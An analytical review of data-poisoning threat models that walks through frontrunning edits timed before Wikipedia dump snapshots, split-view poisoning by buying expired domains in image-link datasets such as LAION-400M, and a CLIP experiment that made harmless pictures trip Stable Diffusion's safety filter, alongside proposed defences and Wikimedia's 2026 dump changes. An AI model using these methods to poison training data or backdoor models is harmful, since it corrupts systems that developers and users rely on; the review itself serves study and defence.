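# Realistic attacker capabilities in data poisoning: timing, dilution, knowledge and cost

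## What a poisoning attacker is assumed to control

Data poisoning means adding or altering training data so that the model trained on them misbehaves. Training data are the examples a machine-learning model learns from, such as labelled photographs for a program that sorts pictures or a very large body of text for a language model. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until the output fits the examples. Anyone who can change the examples therefore has some influence over the model's behaviour.

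Suppose a company trains a program to tell cats from dogs, using photographs sent in by the public. A malicious contributor sends several hundred pictures of dogs labelled "cat". If enough of them get into the training set, the program becomes worse at recognising dogs, and the company will probably notice the drop in its ordinary accuracy tests. A more careful attacker first pastes a small white square into the corner of each mislabelled dog picture. The trained program still sorts ordinary pictures correctly, but it has learned to associate the square with the label "cat", so it labels a dog as a cat when the picture has the square in the corner. Researchers call this a backdoor, meaning misbehaviour that a poisoned model shows only when its input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker, in this case the square. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the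 taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces the first such backdoor, a small patch on images, to 2017.

The story assumes that the pictures reach the training set. Much of the research on poisoning doesn't address whether an outsider could get enough of them there at the right time.

### The capabilities that researchers grant

A threat model describes an attacker's goals, knowledge, capabilities and budget. The NIST taxonomy lists six attacker capabilities against predictive systems, which classify or forecast, and four against generative systems, which produce text or images. Three appear on both lists.

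| Capability | What it means | Predictive | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data control | Inserting or modifying some of the training examples | Yes | Yes |
| Model control | Changing the model's parameters | Yes | Yes |
| Query access | Sending inputs to the running model and seeing its outputs | Yes | Yes |
| Testing data control | Altering the inputs that the model receives after deployment | Yes | No |
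| Label limit | A restriction: the attacker cannot set the labels of training examples | Yes | No |
| Source code control | Modifying the learning algorithm's code or the libraries it uses | Yes | No |
| Resource control | Modifying documents or web pages that the model reads while in use | No | Yes |

Data poisoning requires control of training data. In predictive systems, a backdoor usually requires control of testing data too, because someone has to add the trigger to an input later. If the company's own staff labelled the data for the cat-and-dog program, the label limit would apply, meaning the attacker could not control the labels.

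The entry "training data control" covers both an engineer who can rewrite a finished dataset and a stranger who posts a comment on a page that a web crawler might visit. It does not specify how much of the data the attacker controls, when the attacker can change it, or what that costs. Vassilev and colleagues themselves acknowledge that poisoning attacks are difficult to mount in the real world.

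Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, asked whether an attacker could get poisoned data into a training set at all. They wrote that a vast literature assumes an adversary can modify the training set, then studies how much damage follows, whether the poisoning can stay hidden, how to defend against it and how to defeat the defences. As of 2023, they knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset, and they suggested that one possible explanation was that researchers had neglected the question of access.

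This assumption is still common. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) assumes an adversary who can compromise a fraction of the training set, and justifies this by noting that training data often come from sensors and industrial equipment. The paper argues that a few suppliers make most of these devices and many share the same weakness, so an attacker who can break into one can break into more at negligible extra cost. This is plausible for a factory, but the paper argues it rather than measuring it, and the reasoning does not apply to web pages with thousands of unrelated owners.

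*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) assumes a far more powerful attacker, who knows the training data, the model's design and its parameter values at every step of training. In the most general case, this attacker can also replace up to a fixed number of examples with anything. These assumptions suit the paper's aim of providing a mathematical guarantee, because a guarantee against the strongest attacker also covers weaker ones with the same budget. However, an attack's success under these assumptions is not an estimate of how likely the attack is.

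For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry, asking among other things whether outsiders could reach their training data. All six types of attack they examined had some relevance in practice, but they found that poisoning and backdoor research assumes control of an impractically large share of the data. They give the example of a company where an attacker can reach 1% of the data, and note that most academic attacks require more.

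The respondents were describing their own projects, which may have little in common with text scraped from the open web. On uncurated web data, 1% would be far more than some attacks need. Carlini and colleagues cite earlier work in which certain attacks, such as backdoors, succeeded with as little as 0.001% of the data poisoned. So whether a poisoning rate is "too generous" depends a good deal on the kind of attack and dataset.

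### Three powers over time

Timing causes particular confusion because the word covers three kinds of control. Suppose an attacker posts a harmful page on a Monday. A collector fetches the page and records a date for it. Months later, a training program shuffles the whole collection and happens to process that page after forty million others. The attacker chose when to post the page, could influence the recorded date only indirectly, and had no control over the page's position in the training order.

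An attacker can do damage by controlling only the order of the training examples. In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) changed that order and left the dataset and the model's design untouched. On image and language benchmarks, they could stop a model from learning or introduce backdoors, and a single maliciously ordered pass through the data was enough to slow learning or even erase all earlier progress. But this attack requires access to the training process, which a person who posts on the web or sends pictures to the company in the example does not have.

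A defender can use an example's recorded date, for instance to limit how much any one period contributes to the model. Wang and Feizi (2023) call this date the example's "birth date" in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* and define it as the timestamp at which the example became available for collection. They assume that attackers cannot set it directly, so an attack that starts in June cannot produce examples dated May. From this they derive two measures of an attack, its earliness (how long before the end of data collection it began) and its duration.

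The attacker keeps some indirect influence. Wang and Feizi point out that an attacker can choose which day to submit, or block somebody else's upload and insert the same item later under a later date. Their assumption looks safest where the collector records when it first saw an item, and weaker where the collector copies a date from a web page, since the attacker may own the page.

### What timing means for a dataset, a snapshot and a stream

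How much an attacker gains by choosing when to act depends on how the developer gathers data. With a fixed dataset, someone collects the examples once and everyone trains on the same copy. The attacker has to add poisoned examples before collection ends, so an attacker who first learns of the dataset when it is released is too late.

For reasons of storage, privacy and copyright, the maintainers of many large image datasets publish only a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images later. LAION-5B, an example given by Carlini and colleagues, lists about five billion. The list stays the same, but the content at an address can change, so an attacker who controls an address can replace its image at any time before a given user downloads it. If that control is lasting, the attacker doesn't need to know when the download will happen.

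A snapshot is a fixed copy of a changing source, taken at one time and used for training. Wikipedia and Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, both produce them regularly. To poison a snapshot, the attacker needs the harmful content to be present when the source is copied, and on a moderated site the window for this may be short. Carlini and colleagues describe the window using the time *t* at which a page enters the snapshot and the moderation delay Δ between a harmful contribution and its removal. A harmful edit gets into the copy only if the attacker makes it between *t* − Δ and *t*. If Δ is a few minutes and *t* is unknown, an edit at a random moment will almost always miss the snapshot. If *t* is predictable, the attacker can edit the page just beforehand, which is called frontrunning poisoning.

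A model that learns from a continuous stream keeps updating on whatever arrives, so there is no closing date for submissions and no fixed copy of the data. *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2023) studies models that adjust their parameters on the inputs they receive after deployment, with many users updating the same model at once. In its threat model, the attacker can submit samples at any time but cannot control the order in which they reach the model, which may already have changed in response to an unknown number of other users' inputs. Timing in a stream therefore means position relative to other users' inputs, which the attacker can control only roughly by choosing when to submit. The model also tends to process a poisoned sample only once, whereas conventional training would go over it several times.

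An attacker who poisons data through the open web also depends on luck. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) distinguishes poisoning, in which an adversary has a budget and picks which examples to corrupt, from noise, in which chance determines for each example whether the adversary can tamper with it. Someone who posts harmful text on the open web falls between the two, because they choose the text but may not know whether a crawler will ever fetch it. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) assumes roughly this kind of attacker, who uses the web as any reader or author would, neither knows nor controls which pages end up in the data, and so has only an indirect and probabilistic influence on it.

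The useful quantity in such cases is the inclusion probability, the chance that an attempted injection ends up in the final training data. At a hypothetical 1%, an attacker would need about 25,000 attempts to get 250 poisoned documents into the data.

### Counts, rates and dilution

The poison count is the number of poisoned examples in the training data. The poisoning rate is their share of all training examples, which is *p* / (*c* + *p*) for *p* poisoned and *c* clean examples. If a training set of 1 million documents includes 250 poisoned ones, the rate is 0.025%, or one document in 4,000. If a training set of 1 billion documents includes the same 250, the rate is a thousand times lower, at 0.000025%, or one in 4 million.

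The difficulty of an attack depends heavily on whether it needs a fixed rate or a fixed number of poisoned documents. At a fixed rate of 0.01%, the attacker must place 100 documents in a dataset of one million and 100,000 in a dataset of one billion. Each benign contributor, meaning a person or site that supplies data without intending to harm the model, then makes the attack a little harder. If the attack needs a fixed number, extra benign data doesn't offer this protection, and a bigger dataset may give the attacker more places to insert poisoned documents. The question is unsettled in theory for large language models, but experiments with a few hundred poisoned documents provide direct evidence. The poisoning rate also depends on whether it is measured in documents or in tokens, the words or pieces of words that language models process. For example, 250 unusually short documents make up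 a smaller share of the tokens than of the documents.

Dilution occurs when benign data collected before, alongside or after poisoned data weakens the poisoned data's effect. The most familiar form is a low poisoning rate, but when a model learns from a stream, benign inputs that arrive after an attack can also reduce its effect, whatever the poisoning rate was during the attack.

Defences usually guarantee protection only up to some maximum number of poisoned examples. Wang and Feizi object that in practice nothing may enforce this maximum, because an attacker on the web can post more examples, and one who contributes to a service can pose as many users. Security researchers call such an attacker's accounts Sybil accounts. When they are easy to create, capping each account's contributions does little to limit the attacker.

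### Knowledge of the model and knowledge of the collection

Researchers describe attackers as white-box, grey-box or black-box, depending on whether they have full, partial or no knowledge of the model's internals. A grey-box attacker might know the model's architecture but not its parameters. Vassilev and colleagues regard black-box attacks as the most practical, and white-box attacks as mainly useful for testing systems against the worst case.

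These labels concern the model, but a web attacker may care more about how the developer collects the data. The attacker in Carlini and colleagues' threat model is relatively unskilled and has no insider knowledge, but can read a dataset's published list of addresses and target pages on it. The attacker in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* does not know which pages will be included in the training data, so has to spread material widely and hope some of it is collected. Neither attacker has access to the model's internals.

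### Four questions for every case

A claim that somebody could poison a model is hard to assess until it comes with answers to four questions.

1. When can the attacker act? They may be able to choose the moment at which poisoned data enter, or predict it, or only wait for it.
2. How far do ordinary contributions dilute the poisoned data? This takes in the count, the rate, and whatever benign data arrive later.
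3. What must the attacker know, about the model and about the collection process?
4. What does the attack cost, in money, accounts, labour and exposure to detection? Grosse and colleagues argue that cost belongs in any practical threat model, because an attacker will go ahead only if the benefit exceeds it.

Assumptions about timing, dilution, knowledge and cost affect one another. An attacker who cannot predict when a snapshot will be taken can instead leave harmful material in place for months. That requires a site where nobody will remove it, and the attacker may have to pay for one. An attacker whose material is heavily diluted can submit more, but that takes more accounts and gives moderators more to notice.

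## Wikipedia snapshots and edits timed just before them

Wikipedia is the strongest published case of an attacker choosing when poisoned data enter a training set. In frontrunning poisoning, the attacker edits an article just before it is copied into a snapshot, so the snapshot time must be predictable. Carlini and colleagues found that in 2022 public information was enough to estimate when Wikipedia's copying program would reach a given article.

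### Why a dump keeps an edit that editors undo

The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, publishes snapshots of the site known as dumps. Carlini and colleagues write that Wikipedia forbids crawling the live site, so people who build training datasets download a dump instead. The creators of BERT, an influential 2018 language model, recommended this to anyone who wanted to reproduce their results.

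Suppose someone inserts a false sentence into an article at 10:00. The copying program reaches the article at 10:04, and a volunteer removes the sentence at 10:06. Readers of the website could see the sentence for six minutes, but it remains in the dump and in every dataset that developers build from that dump. The next dump will include the volunteer's correction, but copies of this one that people have already downloaded will still contain the false sentence.

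Wikimedia has traditionally built its dumps in two steps. According to its *Data dumps/FAQ*, the software first lists the revisions (saved versions) of each page, then later fills in the text of each one. Once a harmful revision is on the list, its text goes into the dump, even if editors restore the article before the second step.

The effect of these edits on a model depends on how much of its training text comes from Wikipedia. Carlini and colleagues report that English Wikipedia makes up over 75% of the words in BERT's training set but only 1.5% of the Pile, a broader text collection from 2020.

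### Predicting when the program reaches an article

In 2022, the English Wikipedia dump began on the 1st and 20th of each month and took nearly a day. Several programs ran in parallel, each working through a block of articles in order of ID number. Knowing when the dump began was therefore not enough to time an edit well, because an afternoon edit to one article could make it into the dump while a morning edit to another came too late.

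However, the program processed articles in a fixed order, and its pace barely changed from one dump to the next. If it had reached an article nine hours into the previous run, it would probably reach that article about nine hours into the next. Wikimedia also published live progress reports, which showed when each run started.

Dumps didn't record when the program reached each article, so Carlini and colleagues worked this out afterwards from Wikipedia's public edit histories. If a dump included an article's 14:00 edit but not its 17:00 edit, the program must have reached the article between those times. For a rarely edited article, the gap between edits could be several days, but the times for neighbouring articles in the sequence narrowed the range.

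They then tested how well one dump predicted the next. Their reconstructed times for the earlier dump were off by at most 27 minutes on average, and most predictions for the later dump fell within about 30 minutes of its reconstructed times. Allowing for both errors, they estimated that an attacker could time an edit to within an hour of the true snapshot time, on average. Elsewhere in the paper, they write that an attacker could predict the time "down to the minute", but these measurements don't support that precision.

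Everything the attacker had to know concerned the collection process, and in 2022 all of it was public.

### How long harmful edits last

An error of half an hour would ruin the attack if editors removed every harmful edit within five minutes. To see how quickly editors act, Carlini and colleagues analysed edits to English Wikipedia from January 2021 to June 2022. They searched the edit comments for phrases that usually mark a reversion, an edit that undoes an earlier one. They assumed that each reversion undid the edit immediately before it, and measured the time between the two. This method underestimates the delay when a reversion undoes an older edit.

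| Time after the original edit | Share of eventually reverted edits still in place |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | About 50% |
| 30 minutes | About 35% |
| 1 hour | About 32% |
| 1 day | About 10% |

Most of the fast reversions happen almost immediately. Editors take much longer to find the remaining edits, and they revert only about 3% of the edits between 30 minutes and an hour after they are made. So predicting the snapshot to within a minute rather than half an hour helps an attacker a lot, but an error of an hour is only slightly worse than an error of half an hour.

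This lopsided distribution also explains why the same paper gives the average reversion time as "a few minutes" in one place and 2.5 hours in another. The "few minutes" figure comes from earlier research and fits the typical edit, since half are reverted within five minutes. The 2.5-hour figure is the mean of the new measurements, and a minority of edits that survive for a day or more pull it upwards. An attacker who needs one particular edit to survive should expect it to last minutes, though the long-lived minority matters more for the average across many edits.

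The mean of 2.5 hours looks slightly low, though. If 10% of reversions take more than a day, they add at least 2.4 hours to the mean, and the 22% that take between an hour and a day add at least another 0.2. Rounding could explain a gap this small, but if many of the slowest reversions took several days, the true mean would be much higher.

These figures exclude harmful edits that were never reverted. Such edits remain in successive dumps, so an attacker doesn't need to predict when a snapshot will be taken. Frontrunning is useful for edits that editors would notice and remove.

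### The chance that a timed edit gets in

A timed edit can fail in two ways. If it comes too late, the program has already copied the article. If it comes too early, an editor may revert it before the program arrives. For a given article, the chance of success is therefore a product:

chance of success = (chance that the edit is not too late) × (chance that nobody has reverted it before the copy)

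An earlier edit is more likely to be in place before the program reaches the article, but less likely to survive until then. Suppose an attacker edits an hour before the predicted time, and that this is early enough for 80% of articles (a figure invented for this example). If 32% of those edits survive until the program arrives, the attacker succeeds about 26% of the time (0.80 × 0.32 = 0.256).

Carlini and colleagues averaged the product over every article and searched for the adjustment to the predicted snapshot times that gave the highest average. They knew each true snapshot time only as a range, so they counted an edit as successful only if it was made by the earliest possible time and survived until the latest. Under these worst-case assumptions, the highest average was 6.5%.

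They describe this as being able to poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles. The figure is easier to interpret as a success rate of about one in fifteen for each timed edit. Poisoning 6.5% of the encyclopedia would require a timed edit to every article. The English edition had 7.6 million articles in May 2026, according to Wikimedia Enterprise's *Wikipedia Structured Contents Dataset on Hugging Face*, so the attacker would have to make almost 90 edits a second for a full day. The edition normally receives one edit every six seconds, according to the same page.

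A smaller attack is less far-fetched but still conspicuous. If 6.5% of timed edits reach the dump, getting 250 poisoned articles into it would take about 3,800 edits, all within roughly a day. The attacker can't easily spread them over several months, because a dump of current articles contains only the latest version of each, so poisoned text from January won't be in February's dump if editors have removed it.

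#### Other languages

Carlini and colleagues repeated the analysis for 35 other language editions. The estimated success rate ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Of these editions, 22 were easier to poison than the English one, mainly because the timing of their snapshots was more predictable. A smaller encyclopedia takes less time to copy, which limits how far off a timing prediction can be, and its size changes less between dumps, so the pace of copying is steadier.

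Some of the lowest rates are probably misleading. In editions with few edits, such as Slovak and Slovenian, the edit history gives only a wide range for each snapshot time, so the worst-case method produces a very low estimate. These estimates reflect uncertainty about the snapshot times and don't show that the editions are well protected. Datasets in languages other than English also tend to rely more heavily on Wikipedia. The multilingual version of BERT, for example, was trained entirely on Wikipedia, in 104 languages.

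#### Compared with a random moment

An attacker who edits at a random moment succeeds only if a snapshot happens while the edit is still in place. With two dumps a month, snapshots of an article were about 365 hours apart on average. An edit that stays up for 2.5 hours on average therefore has about a 2.5 / 365, or 0.7%, chance of being included. Carlini and colleagues do not report this figure, but it follows from their numbers. On this basis, predicting the snapshot makes an edit about nine times more likely to be included.

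The real advantage of timing an edit could be larger or smaller. The 6.5% figure for timed edits is deliberately cautious, so a skilled attacker might do better. But the 0.7% figure for random edits depends on the mean reversion time, which is doubtful. If the slowest tenth of reversions took five days on average, the overall mean would be over 12 hours, and a random edit would succeed more than 3% of the time. A timed edit would then be only about twice as likely as a random one to get into the snapshot.

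### What the estimate leaves out

Carlini and colleagues made no edits for this study because they thought it would be unethical to vandalise Wikipedia and see how long the damage lasted. The 6.5% comes entirely from public records of other people's edits, which don't show how editors would respond to thousands of suspicious changes arriving on the same day.

They acknowledge that limits on how fast an account can edit, and bans on the IP addresses behind an attack, would probably keep an attacker well below the estimated rate. Running many Sybil accounts could get around some of this, but it would take more work and create more chances of exposure. The attack has probably become harder since. A 2026 Wikimedia Foundation bulletin reports that a trial of hCaptcha, a test for telling people from bots, deterred malicious automated activity on several Wikipedias, including English, and that the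 foundation will introduce it on all its wikis.

The estimate assumes one edit per article, but an attacker targeting a few particular articles could restore the harmful text after each reversion. This would make the text more likely to be present when the snapshot captures the article, though an editor who has just reverted the same change twice is likely to be watching the page. Carlini and colleagues chose the best timing adjustment after seeing the data. They consider this a minor advantage, because a real attacker could estimate the adjustment from earlier dumps.

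An edit that reaches the snapshot may still not reach the training set. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* criticises the earlier work for not following poisoned text through the extraction and quality filtering that come before training. These steps could remove some of the poisoned articles, but how many is unknown. The 6.5% is therefore best read as the chance that an edit enters the snapshot, which is an upper limit on its chance of entering the training set.

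The case for frontrunning looks fairly strong for a handful of chosen articles, since a few edits would not trigger most of these limits, but it is weak for poisoning a large share of Wikipedia.

### Random order and a holding period

Carlini and colleagues proposed two changes to how Wikimedia makes its dumps. Both aim to make the attacker keep a harmful edit in place longer than editors usually take to remove it.

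The first defence is to copy the articles in random order. The attacker would still know the day of the dump, but not when the program would reach a given article. If a run lasts 24 hours and an edit survives for 2.5 hours, the program has only about a 10% chance of copying the article while the edit is in place. Carlini and colleagues estimate that random ordering would protect 89.5% of articles. Spreading the run over three days would raise this to about 97%, if the same formula held.

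Random order leaves about 10.5% of articles exposed, which is more than the 6.5% estimated for an attack with no defence, but the two figures rest on different assumptions. The 6.5% comes from worst-case timing, while the 10.5% uses the average reversion time and assumes that the attacker edits during the run. A fairer comparison is with an attacker who reliably edits half an hour before the copy. About 35% of that attacker's edits would still be in place, and random order would reduce this to about 10.5%. The calculation also assumes that the attacker can't use Sybil accounts to restore the edit automatically after each reversion.

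The second proposal is a holding period. Wikimedia would copy the articles, wait, and apply trusted editors' corrections from that period before releasing the dump. In the example of the false sentence, the program would still copy the article at 10:04, but the dump would include the volunteer's correction from 10:06. Wikimedia would have to accept changes only from trusted editors, because attackers could otherwise use the waiting period to delete accurate text.

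Half of the reversions in the data happened within five minutes, and 90% within a day. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would therefore reduce the share of harmful edits that remain from 50% to 10%. This looks like the better of the two defences because it works even when the attacker knows the exact snapshot time, and most developers would hardly notice if their copy of Wikipedia were a day older.

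Neither defence helps with text that editors don't recognise as harmful. Carlini and colleagues also warn that reversion times vary, so an attacker could look for neglected articles or languages with few moderators. A one-day holding period might be far too short for a rarely read page in a small Wikipedia edition, even if it is ample for a popular English article.

### How Wikimedia makes its dumps in 2026

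Carlini and colleagues reported the problem and both proposed defences to Wikimedia, whose researchers acknowledged the vulnerability before the paper came out. Wikimedia has since rebuilt much of its dump system, but there is no sign that it adopted either defence.

Wikimedia staff decided on 12 January 2026 to publish files from a new system alongside the old ones and to stop the mid-month run, according to *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026) on Wikimedia Phabricator, the foundation's public task tracker. The dump due on 20 January never appeared, which broke some users' software before anyone had announced the change. In Wikimedia Phabricator's *SQL metadata files problem* (2026), staff confirmed to a bot operator that database files that used to appear on the 1st and the 20th now appear only on the 1st.

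Monthly dumps halve the chance of success for an attacker who edits at a random moment, from about 0.7% to about 0.3%, because snapshots are now roughly 730 hours apart. They do much less against an attacker who can predict when a snapshot will be taken, because that attacker has fewer opportunities in a year but the same chance of success at each one.

The new system also gets its text differently, by exporting articles from internal database tables starting on the 1st of the month, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Airflow jobs to do monthly XML dumps* (2025). Wikimedia Phabricator's *Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1* (2025) describes one of these tables, which holds the current text of every page, as updated daily. In a full test, exporting the complete history took a little over 26 hours for English Wikipedia, about three hours for the French edition, and 36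 seconds for the fastest small wiki.

Those running times measure how long the software takes to write the files, and the text may already have been final when the writing began, so they cannot simply replace the nearly one-day run in the 2022 analysis. If the export works from one fixed version of the table, every article has the same cut-off, and an attacker who learned it would no longer need a separate prediction for each article. But all the edits would have to come shortly before that moment, so rate limits would be a bigger obstacle, and a sudden burst of vandalism would be easy to spot. The tasks that set out the schedule and describe the tables do not give the exact cut-off, and nobody seems to have repeated the 2022 measurements on the new system.

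Two features of the new system could be mistaken for defences against frontrunning. One is what Wikimedia calls reconciliation. According to a status note on Wikimedia Phabricator, software periodically compares the tables with Wikipedia's main databases and repairs revisions that are missing or differ. This makes the copy match Wikipedia more closely, including any vandalism present at the time. A holding period would instead replace harmful text with a later correction.

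The other is a set of checksums, short codes calculated from a file's contents. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* (2025) describes how staff added them so that users can check that a downloaded file matches the published one. They would reveal later changes to the file, and similar checks protect lists of images against split-view poisoning. They don't detect frontrunning, because the harmful text is already in the file when Wikimedia calculates the checksum.

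Wikimedia Phabricator's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* (2025) lists the goals of rebuilding the system as guaranteed levels of service and switching off the old exports. The tasks on scheduling and publication do not mention random order or a holding period. Wikimedia could have added protections without describing them there, but the published plans give no reason to assume it did.

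The old system also remains in use. By August 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation listed the new exports first on *Wikimedia Downloads* and labelled the old XML dumps as deprecated. But staff told users who asked about the old file containing just articles and a few other page types that they had no plans to remove it. Developers who still use that file may be getting something close to what Carlini and colleagues studied, though a new version comes out only once a month.

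### Which copies AI developers use

Frontrunning a public dump works only if developers train on that dump, and many still do. Wikimedia Enterprise, the Wikimedia Foundation's commercial data service, writes that most people who build training datasets download a dump and convert it to plain text with their own software. It offers an alternative, so it has an interest in presenting this as a problem, but some datasets do fit its description. For example, Hugging Face's *wikimedia_filtered*, part of an open training collection called the Common Pile, uses the official dumps from March 2025 and keeps only the latest version of each page, which makes a last-minute edit worthwhile for an attacker.

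Large AI companies may be moving to other sources. By January 2026, most major AI developers had signed up to Wikimedia Enterprise, according to an Ars Technica report that aramis87 (2026) quoted on a discussion forum. Signing up doesn't show which copy a company uses to train its models, and companies may want the service mainly so their products can look up current facts.

The service offers three kinds of access, and the timing problem is different for each:

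- **Snapshot API.** Customers download a bulk copy and decide for themselves how often to refresh it. An outsider has no public schedule to work from, so their chance of success is close to that of a random edit.
- **On-demand API.** Customers request the latest version of a single article. A harmful edit gets through if it is in place when the request arrives, and an outsider would normally have no way to know when that will be.
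- **Realtime API.** Customers receive every change as it happens. A harmful edit will reach them, but so will the reversion. It ends up in the training data only if the developer freezes the collection between the two, or keeps superseded versions.

Private timing therefore offers some protection, even if nobody intended it to. It is no longer limited to paying customers. Wikimedia's *Tech News 2026* (2026) reported in June that free accounts could make 30 snapshot requests a month, up from 15, and 50,000 on-demand requests, up from 5,000. The timing of an older free product was more predictable, because Wikimedia Enterprise had planned to release bulk copies of Wikipedia's web pages around the 2nd and 21st of each month.

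Wikimedia Enterprise also publishes ready-made datasets. In April 2025, it released a test version of English and French Wikipedia on the data-science site Kaggle (Wikimedia Enterprise, *Wikipedia Kaggle Dataset using Structured Contents Snapshot*, 2025). The version on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, comes from a snapshot taken in May 2026. Each article in it includes the date of its last revision and a score estimating how likely editors are to revert that revision.

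Developers could use this information to build their own version of the holding period. They could set aside articles edited just before the snapshot, or those with a high revert-risk score, and check whether the text was still there a few days later. The full-history exports would allow something similar, because they include earlier versions of each article. How well this would work against deliberate poisoning is an open question. The scores are predictions by machine-learning models, and an edit that looks harmless to an editor may also receive a low score.

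Some developers may crawl the live site instead of using these copies, regardless of Wikipedia's rules. The Signpost (2026), a newspaper written by Wikipedia volunteers, reported that bots gathering text for AI training make up an unknown part of the site's apparent readership, and that detection misses a significant portion of bot traffic. An attacker usually can't predict when such a crawler will visit a page. But each additional crawler gives a short-lived edit another chance to enter a dataset, and reverting the edit on Wikipedia won't remove it from that dataset.

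## Expired web domains and lists of links

In split-view poisoning, an attacker who controls a web address listed in a dataset changes what that address serves after the dataset's maintainer has looked at it. The new content stays up until the attacker removes it or stops paying for the address, and everyone who downloads from the address in the meantime gets it. A Wikipedia vandal, by contrast, has to time the edit because volunteers will soon remove it.

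### How images change under a fixed list

LAION is a non-profit that publishes some of the largest lists of image addresses and captions. It explains in *Questions, answered* that it downloaded the images to score how well they matched their captions, then discarded them all. A user may download the images again years later.

By the time someone downloads the files on a list of links, some of the addresses may have new owners. Owners lease domain names, and if they stop renewing one, anybody can register it. Suppose a bakery closes and lets its domain lapse. The list still contains the address of its photograph of a loaf, with the caption "fresh sourdough". A stranger who registers the domain can serve any picture at that address, and a downloading program will file it under "fresh sourdough", with any date the maintainer recorded for the original photograph.

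An attacker who buys an expired domain can't edit the list's captions or add entries to it. But the list is public, so they can see which images a domain would let them control before they pay for it.

### What the domains cost

Carlini and colleagues measured how much of ten datasets an attacker could control by buying expired domains. Three were datasets of faces, mostly of celebrities, and seven were lists of images with captions. They counted a domain as expired if it failed to respond to lookups from two data centres in both May and August 2022, and as buyable if a registrar was then offering it for sale. They left out domains held by speculators, which tend to be expensive and slow to acquire.

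The best-known result is that an attacker could have bought control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M for $60 in 2023. The lists have roughly 400 million and 747 million entries, so 0.01% of the smaller one is about 40,000 images, at 0.15 cents each. The $60 covers one year of domain registration, and an attacker who wants to poison later downloads has to pay for renewals.

Old lists are the easiest to poison because more of their domains have lapsed, but a new list can be vulnerable too. On 30 August 2022, the day COYO-700M came out, an attacker could already have bought control of 0.1% of its images for under $1,000. Its creators had taken nearly a year to collect it, and some of the domains collected first had expired by then. According to the first version of the paper, a budget of $10,000 would have raised the share to only 0.15%, because an attacker would buy the domains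 with the lowest price per image first.

With $10,000, an attacker could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of each of the ten datasets. The 2024 version gives the same range for a budget of $1,000, but the range appears to be left over from the earlier draft.

### Who still downloads the images

An expired domain is useful to an attacker only if people still download the dataset's images from it. To find out whether they did, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset, the three that hosted the most images and three chosen at random. They logged every request and replied that the file did not exist, so they did not poison any data.

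About 15 million requests arrived each month, many of them from search engines and other crawlers. The researchers counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it fetched at least 90% of the listed images on their six domains, including at least one from each, and if at least half of its requests to those domains were for listed images. For Conceptual Captions 3M (CC3M), a list of 3.3 million images, 2,401 internet addresses requested images and 64 met both conditions.

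By this count, the researchers could have poisoned more than 800 downloads. The paper gives the monitoring period as six months beginning in August 2022 where it describes the server, but as twelve months elsewhere. The total would average about 130 downloads a month across the ten datasets over six months, or nearly 70 over twelve. Even the least popular datasets had at least three downloads a month.

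The true number of downloads was probably higher, because the tests would have excluded anyone who spread a download over several IP addresses or wanted only part of a list. The largest lists had fewer complete downloads than some smaller ones because people mainly used them as a source of subsets. However, the logs don't record what people did with the images, so not every download necessarily led to a trained model.

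Timing matters little here. In the logs, some visitors worked through a whole list in a few hours, while others took several weeks or paused and resumed from another internet address. An attacker would have struggled to predict these patterns, but would have reached all of these visitors by owning the domain throughout.

### Poisoning a model without writing the captions

Earlier researchers had poisoned models trained on 3 million captioned images, but they let the attacker write the captions. Carlini and colleagues tested whether poisoning still worked on a list more than a hundred times larger, with captions the attacker couldn't change. They replaced some of the images in their own copy of LAION-400M, then used it to train a CLIP model, which learns to match pictures with text.

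CLIP converts each picture and piece of text into a list of numbers, and training makes a picture's numbers similar to those of its caption. To classify a picture, the model picks the label, such as "apple", whose numbers are closest to the picture's. An attacker who wants the model to mistake a particular picture for an apple therefore needs it to be trained on that picture with captions about apples. The list of links already contains such captions, so the attacker only has to control the images that go with them.

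For each of ten labels, the researchers found 1,000 entries with the label in their captions and images on domains that could be bought, and replaced all 1,000 images with one unrelated picture. Each set of 1,000 made up 0.00025% of the data, or one image in 400,000. The trained model gave the intended wrong label to six of the ten pictures.

They also tried to make harmless pictures trigger the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. The filter uses CLIP to compare a picture with a list of sexual concepts, and blocks it if they are too similar. The researchers used each of ten harmless pictures to replace 1,000 images that LAION had marked as unsafe. They report a success rate above 90% in the main text, but 90%, or nine of the ten pictures, in the appendix.

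This is good evidence that dilution by hundreds of millions of ordinary images doesn't prevent the attack. The success rates are rough because they come from ten pictures per goal and a single training run. Six successes in ten, for example, is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 26% to 88%. The attack also changed only how the model treated particular pictures chosen in advance, which is a narrower effect than a backdoor that works on any picture with a trigger. A developer who removed duplicate images before training would probably have deleted most of the 1,000 identical copies.

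The $60 buys about 40,000 images with whatever captions they have, but the experiment needed 1,000 captions about a particular subject, so $60 is not the price of this attack. The researchers allowed up to $1,000 for the domains behind all ten labels, which is still cheap at an average of up to $100 per label.

### The search for real attacks

An attacker who buys a domain today can't alter copies that people downloaded last year. Many developers who use older datasets may therefore be safe from this attack, and a company that keeps reusing its own copy will stay safe.

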